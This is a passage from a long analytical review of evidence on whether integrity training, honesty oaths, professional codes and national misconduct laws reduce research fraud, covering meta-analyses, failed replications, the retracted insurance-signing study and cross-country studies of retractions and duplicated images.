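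The largest effect came from warning students that plagiarism would be detected and punished. Bilić-Zulle and colleagues studied medical students in Croatia and found that the median essay contained 17% plagiarized text when students received no warning, 21% when teachers told them plagiarism was forbidden, and 2% when teachers said that software would check the essays and plagiarism would be penalized. In the model of rule-breaking, the first warning could only raise the cost of breaking the norm, while the second raised the probability of detection and the sanction.

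The groups were not randomly assigned, but differences between classes would not easily explain a fall from 17% to 2%. Youmans did randomize a warning that Turnitin would check the work, and it made no difference (7.6% matching text with the warning and 7.3% without). His students had little matching text to begin with, and the warning apparently did not mention a penalty, so the two results may be compatible.

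Wager and Marušić told Retraction Watch that plagiarism might respond better to training than other misconduct, partly because the rules are quite technical. Many students don't realize that citing a source does not entitle them to copy large chunks of it. Their other reason was that text-matching tools make small changes in behavior easy to measure.

The first reason suggests that these results will not carry over to fraud. A student who patch-writes may not know the rule, which teaching can fix, but a scientist who invents data already knows that it is wrong. The second reason suggests that training might also reduce some other breaches without anyone noticing, because nobody has an equally easy way to count them. Most participants were undergraduates writing coursework, and most studies followed them only briefly.

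### Larger gains in the meta-analyses

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies into one average, have found much more positive results for integrity training than Cochrane did. Watts and colleagues (2017) pooled 150 effect sizes from 66 studies of ethics teaching in the sciences, with 10,069 participants. An effect size here is the gain from a course divided by the standard deviation of the scores, which lets researchers compare tests with different scales. The average effect size was 0.78 for knowledge, 0.39 for moral reasoning and 0.25 for moral judgment.

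A second meta-analysis, published in 2022, focused more narrowly on research integrity. It excluded much of what Watts and colleagues had counted, such as professional ethics courses for nurses, and also excluded studies that dealt only with plagiarism. The remaining 30 studies had 75 effect sizes with an average of 0.52, which means the average person who took a course would score higher than about 70% of people who had not.

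| Outcome | What it covers | Effect sizes | People | Average gain (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Recalling concepts, facts and procedures | 28 | 1,086 | 0.64 (0.50–0.79) |
| Judgment | Reasoning through ethical decisions | 23 | 803 | 0.41 (0.25–0.56) |
| Sensitivity | Noticing that a problem is ethical | 13 | 407 | 0.42 (0.20–0.64) |
| Attitudes | Endorsing the norms of research | 6 | 184 | 0.46 (0.15–0.77) |
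| Behavior | Actual or planned behavior | 5 | 121 | 0.69 (0.36–1.03) |

Behavior, in the last row, improved more than anything else, but the category included what people planned to do, their moral courage and their confidence in their own abilities. One measure was whether people answered a questionnaire carelessly, which was taken to show a lack of respect for science. These five small results, from 121 people, are not evidence that trained scientists commit less misconduct.

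The 2022 review's findings differ from Cochrane's partly because the two reviews included different studies. For Cochrane, Marušić and colleagues excluded studies without a comparison group, while the 2022 review also included studies that tested a single group before and after a course. People often do better the second time they take a test, and the 2022 review's analysis suggested that studies without a control group may exaggerate gains, especially in knowledge. Marušić and colleagues also chose not to average results across studies because they judged that the courses, outcomes and participants differed too much.

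The choice of test explains another part of the gap. The Defining Issues Test, which measures how people reason about general moral dilemmas, showed no significant improvement in any study in the 2022 meta-analysis, even for courses with large gains on other measures. Watts and colleagues had likewise found smaller effects for off-the-shelf tests than for tests made specially for integrity courses. We would expect this pattern if people learn the course content and do well on questions about it without becoming better at moral reasoning in general. At least one study used the Defining Issues Test, found no significant effect and left out the figures, so the meta-analysis could not include that result.

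Mixing different outcomes can also mislead. Watts and colleagues found larger gains from courses of under 8 hours (0.61) than from courses of 16 hours or more (0.39). The 2022 team suspected this was because short courses tend to test knowledge, which improves quickly, while long ones tend to test judgment, which improves slowly. When they analyzed knowledge and judgment separately, course length made no clear difference to either.

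### Teaching the code, practicing and having to attend

In the 2022 meta-analysis, teaching integrity codes seemed to help only with knowledge, which is its most awkward finding for the view that codes change behavior. Courses in which participants applied ethical guidelines raised knowledge by an average of 0.81, against 0.43 for courses that covered guidelines superficially. For judgment, the average gain was 0.37 in courses that applied guidelines and 1.08 in courses that did not mention them. The team suggested that people resist conclusions they have not reached themselves, or that they think less hard about a problem when the course has already given them the answer.

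This evidence is weaker than it seems, because 1.08 is the average of only three results. Courses that applied guidelines had a somewhat higher average across attitudes, sensitivity and behavior (0.64) than courses without them (0.47). It seems fair to conclude that reading out the rules teaches people what they are. Nobody seems to have shown that it does much more, and the idea that it does harm is a guess.

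One randomized trial in the Cochrane review found that a written policy can have unexpected effects. Rose gave American graduate students cases of authorship disputes between a student and a professor, and showed some of them an authorship policy as well. In one case, the professor had taken first place on a paper from the student's own dissertation. Men who had seen the policy were more likely to say they would report the professor (2.80 against 1.89 on a scale from 1 to 7), while women who had seen it were less likely to (1.94 against 2.79). An average over the whole group would have hidden this difference. It may not be real, though, because the response rate was low and the trial measured only intentions.

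Courses were most effective when they put participants in the position of someone with a problem to solve and dealt with the emotions and pressures involved, for example through role play or an interactive story. These courses had average gains of 1.01 in knowledge and 0.63 in judgment. Courses that discussed cases in a purely intellectual way, which many teachers of research integrity regard as the best method, had average gains of 0.48 and 0.13. The 2022 team found this advantage for every type of outcome and described its other findings as less robust.

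That caution is sensible. The team registered its hypotheses in advance but chose its final statistical models from hundreds of candidates. The model for all outcomes together explained 95% of the variation between groups of studies, but with only 75 results, the fit of a model chosen this way is probably due partly to luck.

Knowledge gains averaged 0.53 in mandatory courses and about 0.7 in voluntary ones, and the difference remained after controlling for other course features. Mandatory attendance made no clear difference to the other outcomes, and the simple averages for attitudes, sensitivity and behavior were if anything higher in mandatory courses. The most likely explanation is that volunteers are more interested and so learn more. If so, requiring attendance does not make a course worse, but trials with volunteers overstate the gains funders can expect when they require everyone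 to attend.

Requiring training also changes what universities and course providers aim for, since they can meet the requirement by recording attendance. Wager and Marušić told Retraction Watch that some training had become a "tick box" exercise, that commercial providers had moved in once it was compulsory, and that they feared some of the money was being wasted. This fits the Oslo survey, in which most new doctoral candidates were unfamiliar with their department's policies despite compulsory training.

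### Good answers and good conduct

The Cochrane review and the meta-analyses are broadly compatible. People who take a good course usually do better on tests of knowledge and judgment soon afterwards, but hardly any studies have tested whether they then do more honest research.

*Impact and Assessment of Research Integrity Teaching* (Crean, Gordijn and Kearns, 2024) reviewed 86 publications on research integrity teaching, 63 of which discussed how to assess it. Unvalidated surveys, meaning questionnaires that nobody had checked to see if they measure what they are supposed to, appeared in 31 of them. Only three mentioned observing anyone. Thirteen publications described behavior as difficult to assess because it takes place in laboratories long after the course, under the influence of supervisors and other pressures.

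Thirteen of the publications claimed that teaching changes behavior and eight that it cannot, all with evidence. However, Crean and colleagues counted a reference to somebody else's study as evidence, so the same study may appear more than once. They suspect that the publications disagree partly because most studies rely on self-reports. They cite a survey in which 93% of participants believed they were honest and trustworthy, while 73% of the same people admitted that they had recently lied or cheated.

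Better questionnaires would solve only part of the problem. In *How is the Impact of Responsible Conduct of Research Education Evaluated?*, Van Loon, Crean and colleagues (2026) searched the literature up to March 2023 and found 162 articles that evaluated integrity courses or presented tests for doing so. Only 46 contained a test that its developers or users called validated. The team identified 15 tests that dealt with research practice and had at least some published evidence of reliability or validity.

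Only two of the 15 measures cover behavior, and both rely on asking people about it. One asks members of a laboratory to rate how often its leader does things such as treating them with respect. None of the 15 came with evidence of criterion validity (agreement between scores and a related outside measure) or evidence that a person would get a similar score on a second occasion. A high score therefore shows that someone can recognize the right answer, but not whether they will act on it. The questions also miss some current problems, including paper mills and the use of AI in research.

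Training can also backfire. *Testing an active intervention to deter researchers' use of questionable research practices* describes an intervention aimed at researchers' own awareness and compliance. The results did not support the main hypothesis, and the intervention seemed to make researchers more inclined to rationalize questionable practices. Earlier work found that some training leaves people overconfident about their ability to handle ethical problems. Someone who has just passed a course may feel entitled to trust their own judgment, even when bending a rule.

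A limited search found no randomized trial from 2025 or 2026 that observed what researchers did after integrity training. Such a trial would be difficult because misconduct is hidden and the likely effect is small. Suppose that a course permanently raises researchers' commitment to scientific norms by 0.46 standard deviations, the average gain in attitudes in the 2022 meta-analysis. Suppose also that the link between norms and fraud in the Dutch national survey (an odds ratio of 0.79 per standard deviation) is entirely causal. Even under these generous assumptions, the odds of fabrication or falsification would be multiplied by 0.79 to the power of 0.46, or about 0.90, and the share of researchers who had committed either in the previous three years would fall from 8.3% to about 7.5%.

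A trial would need about 18,000 researchers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall, even if it could observe every act of fraud. The same calculation for frequent questionable practices gives a fall from 51.3% to about 49.8%, which would also take about 18,000 people in each group to detect. The largest randomized trial in the Cochrane review had 1,462 participants.

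## Experiments on reading a code or signing a pledge

Because misconduct is often hidden, psychologists and economists set up experiments in which people have the opportunity to cheat. They give participants a task and pay them according to the score they report, which nobody can check for any one person. Some participants first see a moral reminder, a code or an oath, and the researchers compare their reports with everyone else's. Since there is no course, investigator or penalty, p × S in the model of rule-breaking is close to zero, and a written norm can work only by raising N, a person's own aversion to breaking it.

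In the best-known cheating task, participants get a sheet of 20 grids, each with 12 numbers, and look for the two numbers in each grid that add up to 10, such as 3.81 and 6.19. After four minutes, a randomly chosen group tears out the sheet, keeps it and writes on a separate slip how many grids they solved. The others hand the sheet in. Both groups should solve about the same number, so if those who kept the sheet report more, the difference is probably due to cheating. Researchers can therefore estimate how much a group cheats but can't tell who cheated. In other tasks, people roll a die in private and report the result, or report whether they solved word puzzles that have no solution.

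### Moral reminders

Mazar, Amir and Ariely (2008), in *The Dishonesty of Honest People*, proposed that many people cheat a little, but only as much as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest. If so, reminding people of morality just before they are tempted should reduce cheating. They asked 229 people to list either as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember or ten books they had read in high school, and then gave them the grids. Two randomly chosen participants would receive $10 for each grid they said they had solved.

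Among participants who kept their sheets, those who had listed books claimed to have solved an average of 4.22 grids, and those who had listed commandments claimed 2.77. Participants who could not cheat solved about 3.1 whichever list they had made, so the reminder of the commandments seemed to have eliminated cheating. In another experiment in the same paper, signing a statement that the task fell under the university's honor system had a similar effect. These results were encouraging for anyone writing an integrity code, since they suggested that a short statement could prevent cheating as well as inspection does.

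The result for the commandments did not replicate. In *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018) had 25 laboratories in several countries repeat the experiment with 5,786 students. The original researchers supplied materials and approved the plan. In the 19 laboratories that met the criteria for the main analysis, students who could cheat claimed 0.11 more grids after recalling the commandments than after recalling books (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.31). The original study had found 1.45 fewer. None of the 19 laboratories found a clear reduction, and the result did not depend on how religious the students were.

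The replication tested the original finding better than it tested moral reminders in general, because the students hardly cheated. Among students who had listed books, those who kept their sheets claimed only 0.15 more grids than those who handed them in, compared with 1.16 more in the original study. Even a perfect reminder could have prevented only that 0.15 in the replication. Verschuere and colleagues also left out the honor system experiment. In FORRT's register of replications, the entry for the original paper, *The Dishonesty of Honest People*, lists no other attempt to repeat any part of it, so the honor system result seems to rest on that paper alone.

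### Signing at the top of the form

In 2012, Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman reported in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, that people were more honest if they signed a declaration of honesty at the top of a form instead of the bottom. People usually sign at the bottom, after they have already lied or told the truth. The evidence came from two small laboratory studies, with 101 and 60 participants, and a field experiment with 13,488 customers of a car insurer. Customers who signed at the top reported driving about 2,400 more miles than those who signed at the bottom. Drivers have a reason to understate their mileage because higher mileage can raise their premium.

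Governments around the world tried to apply the finding. In *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020) mention a local government that spent six months and $15,000 of labor trying to move a signature box. The 2020 paper, whose seven authors included all five from 2012, reported six new studies with 5,794 people. Signing first changed reported performance by between −0.05 and +0.11 standard deviations, and none of the differences was distinguishable from zero. The sixth study repeated the first laboratory experiment of 2012 with 1,235 people, about 12 times as many as the original. Signing first did not reduce the number of people who cheated, the amount they cheated or the travel expenses they claimed. In the comparison group, 56% of people cheated, so a lack of cheating cannot explain why signing first had no detectable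 effect.

Kristal and colleagues compared two positions for a signature and stressed that they were not judging honor codes or oaths in general. Only one of their six studies had a group that signed nothing. In that study, people rolled a 12-sided die twice and reported the total. Those who signed first reported an average of 14.76, compared with 14.48 for those who did not. Honest reports would have averaged about 13.

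While preparing the 2020 paper, the team also noticed in the insurance data that, before the experiment began, the cars of customers who would sign at the bottom had about 15,000 more miles on the odometer than the other group's cars. This gap was six times the size of the effect, and random assignment should not have produced it. The team thought the randomization might have failed, and posted the data.

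Anonymous researchers downloaded the file and found a worse problem, which Data Colada, a blog run by three behavioral scientists, described in 2021. Real drivers mostly cover moderate distances, but in this file as many had driven 40,000 miles as 10,000 or 1,000, and nobody had driven more than 50,000. Many customers had rounded their earlier readings, as people tend to do with large numbers, but the later readings showed no rounding. Half of the earlier readings for customers' first cars were in a different font, and they appeared to be copies of the other half with a random number of up to 1,000 miles added. Data Colada concluded that someone had fabricated the data, but could not tell from the file who. *PNAS* retracted the paper later that year. Data Colada's *Clusterfake* later alleged tampering in the first laboratory study as well.

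This is a rare case in which the record shows how a fabrication came to light. The data were in print for nine years, and other peer-reviewed papers had cited the study 345 times by the time of the failed replication. The anonymous team could find the problem only because the data were public. In the model, posting data raises p, and here it did more than peer review to expose the fabrication. The case also shows how weak the evidence for cheap behavioral fixes can be, even when it appears in a leading journal and informs government policy.

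### Which oaths work

The best evidence that a written promise can reduce cheating comes from a much larger experiment by Janis Zickfeld and colleagues, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2024. About 21,500 people in the United Kingdom and the United States earned money by sorting numbers and then reported their income, on which they owed 35% tax. Nobody punished false reports. Some participants made no promise, and the rest made one of 21 honesty oaths.

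*Do honesty oaths really make us behave honestly?* (Young, 2025) reports that ten of the 21 oaths reduced dishonesty and eleven had no detectable effect. Participants withheld 21% of the tax they owed without an oath and 11.6% with the best oath. *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* (IESE Business School, 2025) uses a slightly different measure, the share of real income that people reported. The oaths raised that share by 3.9 percentage points on average, and the best one raised it by 8.5 points.

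| What the oath emphasized | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The specific act | A promise to be honest when reporting income from the sorting task | Best of the 21 |
| The rule | Misreporting income is forbidden | Second best |
| No middle ground | "Either the reporting is honest or it is not" | Worked |
| A specific cost to others | Less money for the Red Cross | Worked |
| What other people do | How most participants behave | Worked moderately |
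| Personal character | "I am an honest person" | No detectable effect |
| A general social good | "Honesty fosters trust in society" | No detectable effect |
| Feelings about oneself | Guilt, or a threat to one's self-image | No detectable effect |

All but one of the oaths added a longer statement to a basic promise to provide honest information. So people who declared that they were honest and then promised to be honest still cheated about as much as people who promised nothing. The oaths that worked left less room for interpretation. Someone who has promised to be an honest person can understate their income a little and still feel they have kept the promise, but this is much harder after promising to report that income honestly.

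The guilt wording failed even though the survey by Grasmick and Bursik found that people who expected to feel ashamed were less inclined to offend. The results can both be true because people who already feel shame about a breach may avoid it, while telling people they would feel guilty does little to create the feeling.

The eleven oaths with no detectable effect probably had a small one. If the ten successful oaths gained an average of 6 points, the other eleven must have averaged about 2 points for the overall average to be 3.9. With roughly 1,000 people per oath, gains that small are hard to tell from chance. A vague promise may therefore be slightly better than none.

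Typing out the oath instead of ticking a box made two of the oaths more effective, including the best one. Oaths also seemed to work slightly better just before people reported their income than before the task, but that difference was not statistically significant. Prague University of Economics and Business' *Management summary Research Study* notes that neither experts nor laypeople could reliably predict which oaths would work best, although the experts did somewhat better. A committee that drafts a code without testing it would have much the same difficulty predicting which wording will work.

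Smaller studies mostly find that oaths reduce dishonesty slightly. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* found an odds ratio of about 0.79 across its experiments, enough to lower a cheating rate of 40% to about 35%. In one experiment, though, the oath increased dishonesty, possibly because people resented being asked. According to the paper, earlier studies, especially those outside the laboratory, had failed to find an effect.

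*Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* offered some participants a truth-telling oath before a game in which one player could send another a false message. The share of dishonest messages fell from 56% to 41%, a difference that fell just short of conventional statistical significance. The oath was much more effective against lies that hurt the other player than against lies that benefited both. Oaths may therefore work less well against some questionable research practices, because those also benefit both parties. For example, a senior scientist who accepts undeserved authorship from a junior colleague gains a publication, and the colleague gains a patron.

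The wording results suggest that an integrity code may do more if researchers also make a declaration about particular acts when they could break the rule. Verschuere and colleagues' paper includes such a declaration, stating that it reports all data exclusions, manipulations and measures, and how the team chose the sample size. An author who had left out a measure without reporting it could not sign that statement without lying. However, none of the oath experiments tested a declaration like this on scientists, and a specific promise covers only what it names. In Rolfe's plagiarism study, students fixed the copying that the software flagged but left out more citations. Researchers who must declare their exclusions might likewise find another way to make a result look better.

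### Showing professionals a code

Professional codes are longer and more general than any of these oaths. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society for computing, has had one since 1972 and describes it as a basis for ethical decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether the code affects decisions, using 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half learned that the company's culture rested on the ACM code and saw a short version with a link to the full text. The others learned only that the culture rested on strong ethical standards. All participants then chose what they would do in 11 dilemmas, mostly adapted from real questions that developers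 had posted online.

The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among students or professionals. One of the dilemmas resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars run more cleanly when it detected an official test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code (43%) said they would write such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not (38%).

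However, the study was too small to rule out a useful effect. With about 50 professionals in each group, the margin of error on that comparison is around 19 points either way, so the code could have cut willingness to write the software by 14 points without the researchers detecting it. The comparison group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the study measured only the added effect of the code's text. McNamara and colleagues note that in other professions, several earlier studies found fewer unethical choices when people had a code, while others found no significant effect. Nearly all of these studies, including theirs, measure what people say they would do.

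Knowing about the real scandal was more strongly associated with people's choices than reading the code was. Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen case when asked afterwards, and none of them would have written the software. Students who read about corporate scandals may be more careful to begin with, so the story may not have changed anyone's mind. But it describes a specific act and a very expensive punishment, which the code does not.

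Experiments with working scientists have been no more successful. Bruton, Brown and Sacco (2019), in *Ethical Consistency and Experience*, tested whether reading materials could change researchers' attitudes toward questionable practices. Two studies found no significant overall effect, although the results varied with the scientists' experience. The same group then tried a more active intervention, which seemed to make researchers more inclined to rationalize. In *Testing an active intervention to deter researchers' use of questionable research practices*, 201 scientists spent a few minutes writing either about how they upheld integrity in their own work or about why fabrication, falsification and plagiarism are wrong. They then rated 15 questionable practices from 1 to 7. Those who had written about their own integrity rated their willingness to engage in the practices at 2.83, and the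 others at 2.63.

That difference could easily be due to chance, and so could the apparent increase in rationalization (2.71 against 2.34). Both groups had just written about ethics, so the experiment can't show how either exercise compares with doing nothing. The intervention was based partly on the idea that activating people's sense of themselves makes them more honest. One of the studies cited for this was the 2012 signing paper, which *PNAS* had not yet retracted.

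### From small tasks to careers and companies

Unlike the studies of codes, the oath experiments measure actual cheating for money, but the amounts are small. Participants in the direct replication of the signing study could earn about $40 on top of a $2 fee. If the best oath halves evasion when the gain from cheating is a few dollars, it might do much less when a career is at stake.

The experiments also last only minutes. A participant swears an oath and faces temptation almost immediately, whereas a researcher might read a code in the first year of a doctorate and be tempted six years later. Journals could shorten this gap by asking for a promise with each submission, but a researcher ticking the same box for the fortieth time may no longer notice what it says. These one-off tasks cannot show whether an oath's effect fades with repetition.

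Anonymity lets researchers measure the effect of a promise on participants who have no fear of being caught, but it also removes the influence of colleagues, supervisors and reputation. A code could work better in a laboratory where people remind each other of it than it does on a stranger alone at a computer. It could also work worse if the head of the laboratory ignores it and everyone else does the same.

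These results may not extend to companies, because in every experiment the person who made the promise also decided whether to keep it and gained from breaking it. In a company, a chief executive may announce the commitment, a product team may face the deadline that makes it hard to keep, and shareholders may receive most of the benefit if the team ignores it. An oath relies on individuals feeling uncomfortable about breaking it, but those individuals may have no say in the decision. At Volkswagen, software engineers objected to management about the code that evaded emissions tests but did not take their concerns to the authorities.

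## Countries with binding, non-binding and local misconduct rules

Researchers cannot randomly assign misconduct laws to countries, but they can compare countries that have chosen different rules. *An International Study of Research Misconduct Policies* found that 22 of the 40 countries that fund the most research had a national misconduct policy. Some national policies are legally binding and others are only guidance, while some countries leave the matter to each university. If legal force deters fraud, scientists under binding rules should publish fewer fraudulent papers than those under non-binding rules.

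Daniele Fanelli has led two direct tests of this idea. *Misconduct Policies, Academic Culture and Career Stage* (Fanelli, Costas and Larivière, 2015) looked at retracted papers, and *Testing Hypotheses on Risk Factors for Scientific Misconduct* (Fanelli, Costas and colleagues, 2018) looked at papers containing duplicated images.

### Matching suspect papers with their neighbors

Raw national retraction counts would mislead, because journals and fields differ in how readily they retract papers, and countries differ in where their scientists publish. Both studies dealt with this by using matched controls. The retraction study worked as follows:

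1. The team collected 611 papers that journals had retracted in 2010 or 2011.
2. For each one, they took the papers immediately before and after it in the same issue of the same journal, which gave them 1,181 controls.
3. They chose one author from each paper. If any co-author had more than one retraction, they took the one with the most. Otherwise they took the first author or, in a separate analysis, the last author, because those positions usually go to the people most involved in the research.
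4. They assigned the author to the country where that person had mostly worked.
5. They calculated how well the author's country and other characteristics predicted which paper in each group was the retracted one.

Step 5 uses conditional logistic regression, where θ is the odds ratio for binding rules. In a group where one author works under binding rules and the other two do not, the chance that the retracted paper is the one from the country with binding rules is θ ÷ (θ + 1 + 1). If binding rules make no difference, θ is 1 and the chance is one in three. If they halve the odds of retraction, θ is 0.5 and the chance is 0.5 ÷ 2.5, or 20%. The model estimates the value of θ that best fits all the groups together. If all three authors work under the same type of rules, each paper's chance of being the retracted one is one in three whatever θ is, so that group provides no evidence about the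 rules.

Because the papers in each group share a journal and a date, differences in journals' retraction policies cannot explain the results. The team also kept only one paper per author, so someone with dozens of retractions counted once.

They repeated the comparison with 2,226 corrected papers and 4,285 controls. Corrections are a useful check because they carry no stigma and authors often volunteer them, so rules against misconduct should have little effect on them. If authors from some countries had more of both corrections and retractions, the likely explanation would be closer scrutiny of their papers.

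The image study relied on screening instead of retractions. Elisabeth Bik, Arturo Casadevall and Ferric Fang inspected 20,621 biomedical papers from 40 journals by eye, looking for images that appeared more than once. For its breakdown by country, *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications* used the 8,138 papers that *PLoS ONE* published in 2013 and 2014, of which 346 had problematic duplications. It matched each of these 346 with two control papers from the same journal and period that had passed the same inspection.

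Of the 346 papers, 83 used the same image, unaltered, to represent different experiments, which is probably a labeling mistake in most cases. In 186, someone had shifted, rotated or flipped the copy, and 77 showed signs of cutting, patching or other alteration. The team predicted in a public registration that national policies and other risk factors would matter mainly for the last two types, which are more suspicious. As predicted, the unaltered repeats were unrelated to nearly everything the team tested. This is decent evidence that the other two types contain a good deal of deliberate manipulation, and the results below refer to those.

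### What the two studies found

| Type of rules | Countries | Retracted papers | Duplicated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| National and legally enforced | United States, Denmark, Norway | Fewer, with either first or last authors | Fewer |
| National without legal force | UK, Sweden, Finland, Netherlands, Germany, Austria, Australia, Japan, China, South Korea, South Africa and two others | Weak sign of fewer with first authors, none with last authors | No fewer, and possibly more |
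| Institutional only | Spain, France, Belgium, Switzerland, Israel, Poland, Greece, India and six others | Fewer, with either first or last authors | No fewer, and possibly more |

The retraction study compared the countries with each type of policy to all the countries on none of the three lists. As the team had expected, no type of policy was significantly associated with corrections.

Binding rules are the only type that did well in both studies. Fanelli and colleagues were unsure what to expect for retractions, because a misconduct policy might deter offenders or expose more of them. If countries with binding rules catch a larger share of offenders, the true difference in conduct is bigger than the difference in retractions. There was a hint of this in the data. Authors with retractions had more of them each in countries with any kind of misconduct policy, as we would expect if investigators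 there go back through an offender's earlier work. But the team thought of this analysis only after seeing the data, and described it as coarse.

In the retraction study, countries that leave misconduct rules to their universities did about as well as countries with binding law, and better than those with national guidance. If legal force were what mattered, they should have done worst. One possible reason they did not is that a university can dismiss a researcher for breaking its own rules, so a rule without legal force may still carry a heavy penalty.

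### Mostly America against China

The more serious problem is that the group with binding rules is essentially one country, the United States. American scientists contributed to 40.9% of the *PLoS ONE* papers that Bik and her colleagues screened. Fanelli and colleagues also ran a model that allowed for unexplained differences between countries, but they could estimate these only for countries with at least five problem papers, which excluded Denmark and Norway.

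The team calculated that its main tests had over 99% power to detect an odds ratio of 1.5, based on 1,044 papers. That is reasonable for something that varies from paper to paper, such as the number of authors, but not for a national law, because the sample then is three countries. Adding another thousand American papers would improve the estimate for the United States, but we would learn nothing more about what happens when a country makes its rules binding.

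The countries with non-binding national rules have the opposite problem, because they have so little in common. For several countries, Bik and her colleagues reported the ratio of papers with duplicated images to the number expected from the country's share of all papers. About 4.3% of the screened papers had duplications, so multiplying each ratio by 4.3% gives an approximate rate for that country. These rates include simple repeats, which are probably mistakes.

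| Country | Type of rules | Observed ÷ expected | Approximate share of papers with duplications |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Institutional only | 1.93 | 8.3% |
| China | National, no legal force | 1.89 | 8.1% |
| Taiwan | On none of the lists | 1.20 | 5.1% |
| United States | Legally enforced | 0.60 | 2.6% |
| UK | National, no legal force | 0.47 | 2.0% |
| Germany | National, no legal force | 0.34 | 1.5% |
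| Japan | National, no legal force | 0.26 | 1.1% |

China and Japan both had non-binding rules, yet a Chinese paper was about seven times as likely as a Japanese one to contain a duplicated image. Britain, Germany and Japan all did better than the United States with non-binding policies, but Japan was the only country with a significantly lower risk when Fanelli and colleagues compared countries directly. The average for non-binding rules looks poor mainly because China produced so many of the papers. In a later sample of 293 papers with duplicated images, 136 had a first author based in China, compared with 7 in Britain and 5 in Germany.

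India may explain why institutional rules did well in one study and not in the other. The odds of a suspicious duplication were 4.83 times as high for papers with an Indian first author as for papers with an American one. The group of countries with institutional rules also includes France, which had fewer retractions than the United States. The group's average therefore depends on which of its countries supply the most papers.

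The two studies' results also differ for particular countries. German and Australian authors were more likely than American ones to have a retracted paper but, if anything, less likely to have a duplicated image. Perhaps German and Australian institutions are more willing to pursue retractions, or perhaps misconduct there takes forms that don't show up in images.

Countries' misconduct laws also overlap with their academic culture and publication incentives. Fanelli and colleagues tested culture and incentives as two other explanations, regrouping the countries for each. The United States is grouped with countries that have an Anglo-American academic culture, where people are supposed to criticize each other freely, and with those where publications affect careers but do not earn cash. China is grouped with countries that have hierarchical universities and weak regulation, and with those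 where scientists receive cash for papers. Binding law, open criticism and the absence of cash rewards were all associated with fewer duplicated images, but these findings largely reflect the same comparison between the United States and China. The 2015 paper acknowledges that there are "simply not enough countries" in each group to tell the explanations apart.

Neither study adjusted for national income or the general strength of a country's legal system. An analysis presented at the Peer Review Congress did adjust the retraction rates of 167 countries for income per person, rule of law, control of corruption, press freedom and other factors, but its subject was democracy, not misconduct policy. Causation could also be reversed, since countries whose scientists already care about integrity may be more likely to pass laws about it.

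The evidence that binding rules work better than soft law is much weaker than the headline results suggest. The Chinese figures show that a national policy without legal force does not guarantee good conduct. The Japanese, German and British figures show that good conduct is possible without binding rules, but not how much of it, if any, is due to the policies.

### Cash for papers

The most striking incentive in these studies is the cash bonus for publishing. *Publish or impoverish* examined 168 policy documents from 100 Chinese universities and found rewards of $30 to $165,000 for a single paper in an indexed journal. The average reward had risen over the previous ten years. These payments directly raise G in the model of rule-breaking, G > p × S + N.

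Countries that paid scientists this way (China, South Korea and Turkey) had more duplicated images. They also had more retractions when the team analyzed last authors, but not first authors. Countries that tie publications to careers, such as the United States and Germany, or to university funding, such as Britain and Australia, had no more retractions or duplicated images than others, and sometimes had fewer. Fanelli and his colleagues therefore doubt that pressure to publish is a major cause of misconduct in general. The Dutch national survey linked publication pressure to questionable research practices but not clearly to fraud. The two findings are compatible because retractions and altered images mostly reflect the more serious breaches.

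In a follow-up study, *Do individual and institutional predictors of misconduct vary by country?*, Fanelli, Schleicher and colleagues (2022) matched 293 of the papers with duplicated images to 586 controls whose first authors worked in the same country. The papers in each group therefore came from places with the same laws, culture and wealth. The design can show which researchers within a country are most at risk of misconduct, but it cannot test whether binding rules work.

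In China and South Korea, the risk was higher for highly productive researchers early in their careers, for highly cited researchers and for those at lower-ranked universities. In other countries there was no such pattern, and highly cited authors had a lower risk. This fits the way Chinese universities paid for publications. Universities in the lowest of China's three official tiers paid an average of $1,661 for a *PLoS ONE* paper, more than four times as much as those in the top tier. 70% of the payment policies rewarded only the first author. Early-career researchers also have less reputation to lose.

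This is probably the best evidence that cash rewards encourage misconduct. But if the size of the payment matters, the risk should rise from the top tier of Chinese universities to the bottom, and the team found no clear difference between the three tiers when it added them to the model. Only position in an international ranking mattered. South Korea contributed just 10 of the 146 problem papers from the two countries, so any other feature of Chinese science could explain the result. One reviewer suggested a difference between cultures of shame, where people mainly fear being caught, and cultures of guilt. The team also noted that researchers in richer countries might manipulate images more skillfully, in which case screening would miss more of their fraud.

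### Colleagues who can object

Fanelli and his colleagues took the idea that hierarchy encourages misconduct from the social scientists Lee and Schrank, who argued that fraud should be most common where governments put growth ahead of regulation and where laboratory heads have great power over their juniors. Lee and Schrank named China, Japan and South Korea as examples, and expected the least fraud in Britain and the United States.

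Britain and the United States had fewer retractions, as predicted. But the countries with significantly more were a middle group that included Germany and Taiwan, while China, Japan and South Korea did not clearly differ from the rest. The image study matched the predictions better, although Japan, which was expected to be among the worst, had the lowest rate of the countries that Bik and her colleagues listed.

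The studies also tested whether mutual criticism within research teams reduces fraud. A colleague down the corridor can ask to see the raw data more easily than one on another continent, so larger teams that work close together should produce less fraud. In the image study, larger teams had a lower risk than smaller ones spread over the same distance. In the retraction study, papers with more authors were more likely to be corrected later, but no less likely to be retracted. When the 2022 team compared papers within the same country, the effects of team size and international spread were weak and not statistically significant. Checking by colleagues may still reduce fraud, but these studies measured it only crudely, because the number of authors on a paper is a poor guide to whether any of them felt free to object.

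### Countries that changed their rules

Studying one country before and after a reform avoids comparing countries as different as America and China. Sweden would be a good test. Both Fanelli studies listed it among the countries with non-binding rules, but in 2020, after a notorious case, it set up a national misconduct board backed by legislation, according to the Australia Institute's *Research integrity watchdogs*. Researchers could screen Swedish papers from before and after 2020 and compare the change with that in Finland, which was on the same list.

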